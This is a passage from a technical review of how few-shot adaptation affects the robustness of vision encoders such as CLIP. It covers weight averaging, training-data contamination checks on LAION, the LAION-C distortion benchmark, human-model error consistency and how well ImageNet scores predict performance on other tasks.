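2. Adapt the model using K ordinary images per class.
3. Test the adapted model on the same ordinary and shifted images, without further training.
4. Repeat with other draws of the K images and average the results.

The change in shifted accuracy between steps 1 and 3 is the relative robustness of the adaptation. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran such a test on CLIP with 16 images per ImageNet class. Their own method, GMixout, trains a small random part of the weights at a time and holds the rest at a running average of their earlier values. The last row, for comparison, shows ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet.

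| | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 62.0 | 51.6 | 76.4 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
| CoOp, 16 images | 71.5 | 64.2 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp, 16 images | 71.0 | 64.0 | 50.6 | 76.2 | 48.7 | 59.9 |
| GMixout, 16 images | 73.4 | 65.8 | 49.3 | 77.3 | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuning, all images | 83.7 | 73.9 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 56.5 |

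All three few-shot methods raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on ImageNet-A. The average is misleading because it includes ImageNetV2, which has the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, so almost any training on ImageNet raises accuracy on it. Without ImageNetV2, CoOp's average is 0.6 points below zero-shot CLIP's. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet raises accuracy by 12 points on ImageNetV2 but lowers it by 11 to 12 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

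*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. Adapting a CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 78.0%, but its average accuracy on five ImageNet variants barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.9%. Within that average, accuracy rose 10 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell almost 10 on ImageNet-R.

### The first systematic study

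Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether findings about robustness from large training sets also hold for small ones. They used three datasets:

- ImageNet, with 1, 5 or about 13 training images per class and five variants as shifted tests.
- iWildCam, photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, with 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 training images and a shifted test from other cameras.
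- Camelyon, tissue slides with and without tumours, with 1,500, 7,500 or 15,000 training images per class and a shifted test from another hospital.

Only the ImageNet conditions are few-shot in the usual sense. Even the smallest iWildCam set has up to 480 images of some species.

The table shows average accuracy over the three training-set sizes. DINO is an early self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet photographs. The new classifiers sit on top of frozen encoders and were trained only on the labelled images.

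| | ImageNet: ordinary | shifted | iWildCam: ordinary | shifted | Camelyon: ordinary | shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| DINO, new classifier | 56.7 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

On ImageNet, replacing CLIP's class-name vectors with a new classifier reduced its ordinary accuracy by a quarter and its accuracy under distribution shift by more than half. This happened with the encoder frozen, so freezing it doesn't guarantee robustness, and distorted features can't be the cause of the drop. The new classifier learned from only a few photographs, so it may rely on features that drawings and sketches lack.

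On the other two datasets, iWildCam and Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP does badly and the labelled images help. DINO also beats CLIP on both, despite its much smaller training set. On the shifted test data, its lead is only 0.7 points on iWildCam, which could be chance, but 7 points on Camelyon.

Singh and colleagues then tried several methods designed to protect robustness, counting a method as successful only if it improved both effective and relative robustness. Most succeeded on ImageNet. On Camelyon, some methods that succeeded with the full training set failed with smaller ones. With all 302,436 training images, CLIP with LP-FT scored 11.3 points higher on images from the new hospital than their reference encoder, and CLIP with Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, scored 9.5 points higher. With 7,500 images per class, neither beat the reference. A method that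 protects robustness with plenty of data therefore also needs testing with little data, especially on images unlike ImageNet's.

### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, turned the ImageNet variants into training sets. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant in turn. If A_pre,j is the original model's accuracy on variant j and A_i,j its accuracy after fine-tuning on variant i, the robustness improvement is

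RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} (A_i,j − A_pre,j).

The final score averages this over all eight choices of i. The table lists this score for one transformer design with three kinds of pre-training. All the models had also learned ImageNet's labels beforehand.

| Adaptation | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | LAION-2B (two billion captioned images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.1 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | +0.5 | −37.1 |
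| LoRA | +0.9 | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| Linear probe | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION model was the most accurate of the three on the variants, averaging about 60%. Fine-tuning reduced this to a little over 20%, about half the average of the model trained only on ImageNet. So larger pre-training sets don't always produce a more robust model. But the reversal depends on the method of adaptation, because with a linear probe the LAION model lost only 2 points and stayed well ahead.

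Hwang and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the collapse. The LAION model didn't simply overfit sooner, because it learned the new images more slowly than an ImageNet-21k model that kept most of its robustness. Drawings and cartoons don't explain the collapse either, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs caused a similar one. When they fine-tuned a LAION model on a few ImageNet training photographs per class, accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted images, and it fell most with the fewest photographs. Why models with the largest pre-training sets are affected most is still unexplained.

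The main comparison used the same optimiser and learning rate for every model, which may have suited the LAION model badly. But in the experiment with few photographs, the loss of robustness persisted at different learning rates and training lengths.

Some of the small gains are also doubtful. Three of the eight variants are altered copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet-only model's accuracy on cartoon versions of those photographs rose from 66.2% to 92.2%, probably because the model had already been trained on corrupted versions of the same photographs. Without the ImageNet-C round, the +1.3 in the table falls to about +0.6.

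### Training for robustness on small datasets

Results on ImageNet-RIB favour linear probes for models with very large pre-training sets, but *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that full fine-tuning works best when the training is designed for robustness. The study trained 1,440 models, combining 40 pre-trained encoders, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, including ones of aircraft, flowers and pets.

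The training is adversarial. For each image x, a program searches for a nearly invisible change that makes the model's error as large as possible, moving no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. One loss trains only on the altered image x′. The other, TRADES, trains on the original and penalises any difference between the two predictions:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

CE is the usual classification loss for the correct label y, KL measures how far apart the two predictions are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

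The tests covered unaltered images, three kinds of adversarial change, and common damage such as blur, noise and snow. The best model averaged about 66% over all datasets and conditions. It was a convolutional network, pre-trained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and fully fine-tuned for 50 passes with TRADES. The best linear probe averaged about 43%, and the best result from five passes of full fine-tuning was about 41%. With these two methods, which take less compute, adversarially pre-trained encoders did best.

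These results apply only to digital alterations. The study used small datasets but didn't vary the number of images per class, and its encoders have at most 90 million parameters. The results can help someone choose a model for noisy or manipulated images, but they don't show that full fine-tuning on 16 photographs per class preserves robustness to other kinds of images.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

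Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a simple way to recover lost robustness. Their method, WiSE-FT, is a form of weight-space ensembling:

1. Start with a zero-shot classifier, consisting of an image encoder and the class-name vectors. Save a copy of all its weights, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the classifier on the labelled images to get new weights, θ₁.
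3. Choose a number α between 0 and 1 and mix each pair of weights: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, an equal mix (α = 0.5) gives 0.25. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running the original. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights would usually give useless predictions, but fine-tuning seems to keep the weights close enough to their starting values for averaging to work. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the two models also complement each other. In their tests with linear classifiers, the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted images, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary images.

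They fine-tuned a CLIP model on all of ImageNet and tested mixtures on ImageNet and five variants.

| α | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

The equal mixture beats the fine-tuned model by 9.2 points on the variants and slightly on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task.

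There is less evidence on training with few examples. With 16 images per class, the equal mixture scored 72.4% on ImageNet and 78.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 68.3% and 77.6% for zero-shot CLIP. The comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model before averaging, so we can't tell how much the averaging helped, but fine-tuning on few images evidently doesn't have to cause the kind of collapse seen in ImageNet-RIB. In a separate test of linear classifiers on seven datasets, using only ordinary images, small values of α worked best with one image per class and larger values with more images. A fixed α of 0.5 may therefore give too much weight to what the model learned from one or two examples.

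Averaging can also hurt performance when the zero-shot model is poor. On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP is close to guessing. Singh and colleagues found that the equal mixture scored a mean of 60.0% on the new hospital across the smaller training sets, while the fine-tuned model alone scored 87.7%. They list WiSE-FT as the only method that improved robustness in every condition on Camelyon, but they set α to 1 on that dataset, which means no averaging.

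The results on iWildCam conflict. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging raised the score on new cameras from 39.9 to 46.1, but Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, who used a smaller CLIP model, found that it lowered the score from 36.4 to 31.1. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly in both studies, so its accuracy alone doesn't predict whether averaging will help.

Like other settings, α is hard to choose because users seldom have labelled shifted images. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) chooses it on ordinary validation images. In the table above, this rule would pick a value near 0.70, which scores about three points lower on the variants than the best mixture. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which covers a model for finding fashion products, instead chooses α on the benchmarks it reports, arguing that tuning a single number carries little risk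 of overfitting. For the CLIP model in the table, the best α beats 0.5 by only half a point on the average of the variants but by 2.4 points on ImageNet-A, so choosing α on the reported benchmarks can matter when a paper highlights one test set.

### What to report with a few-shot gain

A paper that claims a few-shot gain should give enough information for readers to tell whether the gain came at the expense of robustness:

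- The accuracy of the model before and after adaptation, on ordinary images and on each shifted test set separately. An average can hide a large loss, particularly if it includes ImageNetV2.
- The number of labelled images per class, the number of draws, and how much shifted accuracy varied between draws.
- Which weights changed, and whether the classifier started from class names or from random values. *A3B2* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the image encoder of an image-text model on few examples can reduce robustness, so results for the text encoder alone may not carry over.
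- How the researchers chose α, the learning rate and other settings, and whether they used any shifted images to do so. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, while accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. If several settings do equally well on ordinary images, the paper should give the range of their shifted scores.

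## Checking whether the test images are new to the model

The ImageNet variants measure robustness to unfamiliar images only if the model did not see similar images in training, which is doubtful for models trained on web data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP's training data probably included most of the styles in existing robustness tests, and calls for harder tests.

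### Copies of test images and images of the same style

Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. Sample contamination means that the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images, such as a cropped or resized version of a pencil sketch of a beagle that appears in the test. Domain contamination means that it contains other images in the same style, such as other sketches of beagles or teapots.

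With sample contamination, the model may remember the answers, so its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy even on other sketches. With domain contamination, the score can be a fair estimate of accuracy on sketches, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a style it had never seen.

Models trained on ImageNet have some sample contamination too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) counted near-copies of test images in ImageNet's training set and in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M has near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. For the ordinary ImageNet validation set, ImageNet's training set has the higher share, at 2.67% compared with 0.14% for LAION-400M.

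### Removing the near-copies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP features. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a sketch with many close matches on the web may show a common object drawn in a common way, which would make it easier to classify anyway.

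They therefore removed the close relatives and trained CLIP again from scratch. For a test image t and a training set D, let

s(t, D) = the highest similarity between t and any image in D.

The researchers started with a version of LAION that had 200 million images, from which they had already removed duplicates. They deleted every image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet's training set. They also added ImageNet's training images to make the two collections comparable.

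| Removed from the training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Images too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Images too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Images too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Without the near-copies, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points, about a tenth of its earlier score. It was still about 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

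Removing close relatives of the test images from the training data changed accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by about one percentage point at most. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) attribute CLIP's robustness on natural variants at least partly to data overlap, but the retraining results suggest that near-copies can't explain much of that robustness.

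This experiment did not remove domain contamination, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals in the training data. Removing a whole style would have required a program that recognises it, and they doubted that anyone could draw the boundary fairly. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

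### Removing the whole style

A year later, an overlapping team built such a program. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, presented at ICLR 2025, separated photographs from renditions in four steps:

1. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions have flat or simplified texture.
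2. They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept two, one for detecting natural images and one for detecting renditions.
3. They made both classifiers strict. On validation images, 98% of the images that each one accepted belonged to the right group. The cost was that the first found only 41% of the natural images and the second only 35% of the renditions.
4. They ran both on the 200 million LAION images and discarded everything that neither could place with confidence.

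This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The same classifiers show how common renditions are in each training set.

| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 200 million images | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION after the 2023 removal of close relatives | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |

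The strict figures are minimums, because the strict classifier misses most renditions. The true share in LAION may be much higher than 7.9%, since 26% of the 19,000 hand-labelled images, which the paper describes as random, were renditions. The table also shows that the earlier experiment left at least 12 million renditions in LAION after removing 12.4 million close relatives.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions, so they cleaned those too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked by hand, 22 were natural images and 119 were ambiguous. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Five of the seven come from DomainNet, a collection that includes paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.

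| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. The first two rows give the most informative comparison because their training sets share 44 million images. The random sample also contains ambiguous images, which could have helped the model trained on it.

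The paper notes that the researchers didn't control which objects the images show, so the added renditions might include more of the objects in the tests. That would probably have raised accuracy on photographs too, but it fell slightly. The classifiers also make mistakes, so some renditions must remain in LAION-Natural, which would make the measured drop too small.

On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample, and this ratio changed little between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Current encoders train on billions of images, so applying the ratio to them is an extrapolation, though nothing in the results suggests that the gap closes as training sets grow.

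The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can do well on sketches without training on copies of the test images, but only if it has trained on other sketches or something like them. A model trained on photographs still scores 17.8%, far above chance (below 1% on these tests), so it learns something that carries over to drawings.

### How much other styles help

A model trained on the web has seen many styles, and this variety might help it recognise objects in a style it hasn't seen. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training CLIP models on photographs plus selected styles from DomainNet, then measuring how well each model recognised sketches of the same objects.

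| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that aren't among the possible answers | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of possible answers that are never correct in this test | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3 |

Training on the four other styles (paintings, clip art, infographics and doodles) closed 43% of the gap between the worst and best results, so some of CLIP's success on unfamiliar styles is real generalisation. But it depends on the style. When doodles were left out, training on the other styles didn't help, and Kempf and colleagues found that doodles shared few features with the other images.

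Sketches of unrelated objects raised accuracy by another 6.8 points. Images like these stayed in LAION after the 2023 removal, which helps explain why CLIP still did so well.

The 28.1% score is surprising, because these models were trained on more sketches than those that scored 30.1%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show certain objects, a model can learn that any sketch must show one of those objects, which is wrong for every image in this test.

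These models were small and were trained on far fewer images than LAION contains. The results held for three sets of captioned photographs and several encoder designs, but the percentages may not apply to a large commercial encoder.

### New distortions for models trained on the web

Instead of removing familiar images from the training data, researchers can create unfamiliar test images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this for image corruptions. Blur, noise and JPEG damage are all common on the web, so ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar damage. Their replacement uses six artificial distortions:

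- **Mosaic** divides the image into tiles and replaces each with a small picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short line segments in its original colours.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
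- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues applied every distortion at each strength to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, where random guessing would score 6.25%.

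### Is LAION-C really less familiar?

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures, which shows that the old corruptions are familiar. They report no matching search for their own distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular on the web, and the code for their glitch effect was inspired by a public program for making glitch images. Their geometric shapes also resemble a distortion from an earlier robustness test.

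Li and colleagues also cite LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that it is new to the models. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, most good models score about equally well, while on LAION-C their scores are lower and more spread out. If a test is easy, either the models generalise well or the test isn't new to them. But a test can also be hard because the distortion destroys information. At the highest strength, the stickers cover 92% of the object on average. Li and colleagues also chose the strengths so that either people or a standard model would be guessing at the top level, so much of the difficulty is deliberate.

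Their third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two collections of images. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Of the three arguments, only this one relies on a measurement of both tests against the training data, but the measurement compares whole collections. A million glitch-art images would be half a percent of a collection of 200 million and barely change its average, yet a model could learn a lot from them. The distance is also calculated from a CLIP encoder's features, which may not represent unfamiliar distortions well.

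Together, the arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to the model than ImageNet-C, but they don't show that any particular distortion is absent from the training data.

### Can anyone solve it?

A hard test is useful only if the images still contain enough information to find the answer. Li and colleagues checked this for LAION-C by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images, so most of LAION-C is solvable.

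The strongest stickers are an exception. The fine-tuned model scored only 14.3% on them, so there may be little left to learn from. The paper's figures for stickers and geometric shapes are also inconsistent. In the overall table, the model scores 64.4% on geometric shapes before fine-tuning, but its scores at the five strengths average only 12.3%. For stickers, the two figures are 24.6% and 45.4%. The scores after fine-tuning are more consistent, at about 90% for shapes and between 61% and 67% for stickers, so the conclusion that both are mostly solvable still holds.

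The fine-tuned model may also rely on cues that people would never use. The check therefore shows that the images contain enough information to guess the category, but not that the object is still recognisable.

### People against models

Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for good results. The practice rounds used other distortions, so the students couldn't prepare for the ones in the test. The table compares their accuracy with that of three of the models.

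| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
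| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA-02 beats the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. Another version of EVA has the highest overall score, 67.5%. Only a few years earlier, people did far better than the best models on distorted images.

The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the best student's result on each distortion, so it combines several people. Each student saw only two of the distortions, with 300 images of each, and about six students saw each distortion. With 300 images, the margin of error is about five points either way. EVA-02 and the best person differ by less than that on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, so it is fair to conclude that they are about equal on these.

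The models' clearest wins over people should be interpreted with more caution. The shapes and stickers hide between 62% and 93% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise the remaining background. A model that infers a boat from a strip of water has used a shortcut, even if its answer is right. The time limit may also have lowered people's scores.

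But the progress doesn't depend on these cases. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images alone, EVA-02 averages 63.3%, the best people 64.0% and ResNet-50 22.5%. This ResNet-50 is well trained and scores 81.2% on ImageNet, only nine points below EVA-02. If EVA-02 had merely become familiar with the usual test corruptions, it shouldn't have such a large lead on these three. EVA-02 was trained on a merged collection of 38 million images, not on LAION, so the comparisons with LAION are only indirect evidence about its training data. Still, a smaller collection probably has fewer glitched pictures.

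LAION-C also puts most pairs of models in the same order as ImageNet-C does. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two tests have a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They therefore agree on about 83% of pairs. A test whose images are no longer new to the models can still rank most of them correctly, even if its scores no longer measure how they handle unfamiliar images.

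### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different images, which would suggest that they recognise objects in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

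c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and if c_obs is the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 1 means both fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 70 of 100 images right. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the images. If they are both right on 60 images and both wrong on 20, they agree on 80%, so κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52.

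Error consistency near zero is good evidence that two observers use different methods, but high error consistency doesn't prove that they use the same one. In the original experiments, 16 ImageNet-trained networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The networks' consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

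On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 between models and people, though their figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. This may well be true, but their data only weakly support it, for three reasons.

Only one person saw each LAION-C image, so there is no measure of how consistent two people would be with each other. If their consistency were 0.45, the best models would already be as consistent with a person as another person is.

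A difference in accuracy also limits error consistency (κ). Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can be both right or both wrong on at most a fraction 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images, so κ can't be high if one is much more accurate than the other. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-02 scores 93.6% and the average person 53.1%, so κ can't exceed 0.14 however alike they are. A model can therefore look less human because it is more accurate. Over the whole of LAION-C, the limit for EVA-02 is about 0.61.

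The mix of distortion strengths has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare each model with a single list of human answers that covers both very easy and nearly impossible images. Suppose two observers each get 90% of the easy half right and 10% of the hard half, with independent mistakes within each half. They agree on 82% of the images, against an expected 50%, so κ is 0.64, but only because both find heavily distorted images harder. Earlier studies usually calculated κ separately for each strength and then averaged, so their values aren't directly comparable with the similar range that Li and colleagues found for older models.

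Better evidence comes from an older dataset in which several people classified each image. Klein and colleagues reanalysed its results for 52 models by repeatedly drawing random samples of the answers. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people. The differences between models were much less certain, and each model's 95% interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 images, the interval for a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

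Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the same dataset but compared models and people at similar levels of difficulty. For each distortion and strength, they calculated

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to logits, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. They then sorted the distortions into four groups by this score and set aside the group in which people could only guess. Image-text models were the most consistently similar to people in the two middle groups, but no model came close to the agreement between people. On moderately distorted images, several models nearly matched people on a different measure, which is how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

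A model can therefore become more accurate on unfamiliar images and still make different mistakes from people. It can make real progress on distorted images by using cues that people ignore. The risk for users is that its failures will be hard to anticipate, because it may miss an image that any person would find easy.

### When the training data is private

The experiments that removed near-copies and renditions required access to the training images and training new models from scratch. Even for CLIP, the researchers had to use a substitute dataset, LAION, because OpenAI hasn't released the original 400 million images. They assumed that LAION is similar enough.

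For an encoder such as Perception Encoder or Xray-Visual, outsiders can't count the near-copies of test images in the training data, estimate what share of the data is renditions, or find out how the model would perform without these images. It is therefore unclear why these encoders score highly on ImageNet-R. This matters less to someone who wants to classify paintings than to someone with images from a new kind of sensor.

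Multimodal language models have the same problem. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether such models, including GPT-5.4, can identify the distortion in an image. It lists as a limitation that some models may have seen the test images through public image-quality datasets, with unknown effect.

Unfamiliar tests also become less useful over time. LAION-C has been public since 2025, and anyone can apply its distortions to other photographs. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis, but outsiders can't check whether developers comply. A high score from a model released in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a model in the original study.

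Users can rule out sample contamination by testing a model on unpublished images made after its release. This doesn't rule out domain contamination, because the new images may be of a kind, such as sketches, that the model was trained on. To rule that out, users would need a kind of image that was rare in or absent from the training data, which only the developer can confirm.

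## Checking whether a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks

Even on images that are new to a model, a high score is useful only if it predicts performance on the user's task. Researchers call this the benchmark's predictive validity, and they have checked it most often for ImageNet. ImageNet rankings carry over almost perfectly to some collections of web photographs, but they predict performance poorly on several medical, ecological and robotic tasks.

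### How to measure predictive validity

The check takes four steps:

1. Score many models on the benchmark and on the target tasks, adapting every model in the same way.
2. Correlate the scores, then the ranks.
3. Repeat step 2 with the strongest models only, because users choose among those.
4. Work out what a user would lose by trusting the benchmark.

One measure for step 4 is regret, the best model's score on the task minus the task score of the model that the benchmark ranks first. Another is the overlap between the benchmark's top three models and the task's top three, calculated as the number of models on both lists divided by the number on at least one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between a test of common sense and a practical task, with little overlap in the top three.

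Step 3 needs care, because a narrower range of models lowers a correlation by itself. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of benchmark scores among the selected models divided by that among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the selected models is

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²).

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.25, r′ is only 0.46. Each extra point on the benchmark still predicts the same gain on the task, but the differences between the selected models are now small compared with the scatter. A lower correlation among the top models therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark has stopped working for them. It does make the benchmark less useful for choosing among them, and their ImageNet scores fall in a very narrow range. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025)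 found that all the image-text models it tested that were newer than CLIP had a zero-shot accuracy between 83% and 85%.

### Evidence that ImageNet predicts well

The classic study, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), correlated the ImageNet accuracy of 16 convolutional networks with their average accuracy on 12 datasets, including ones of food, cars, pets and flowers.

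| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch on each dataset | 0.55 |

The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged only from 71.6% to 80.8%, so a wide spread in accuracy can't explain the high correlations. Averaging over 12 datasets does raise them, because it smooths out cases where a network suits one dataset unusually well. The correlation with performance on a single dataset is likely to be weaker.

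The 0.99 correlation also depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues measured it on networks they had retrained with the same settings. When they used publicly released versions instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they changed average accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning largely removed the problem. Current encoders such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 differ in training data and objectives as well as in such settings, so a correlation measured across network designs may not hold for them.

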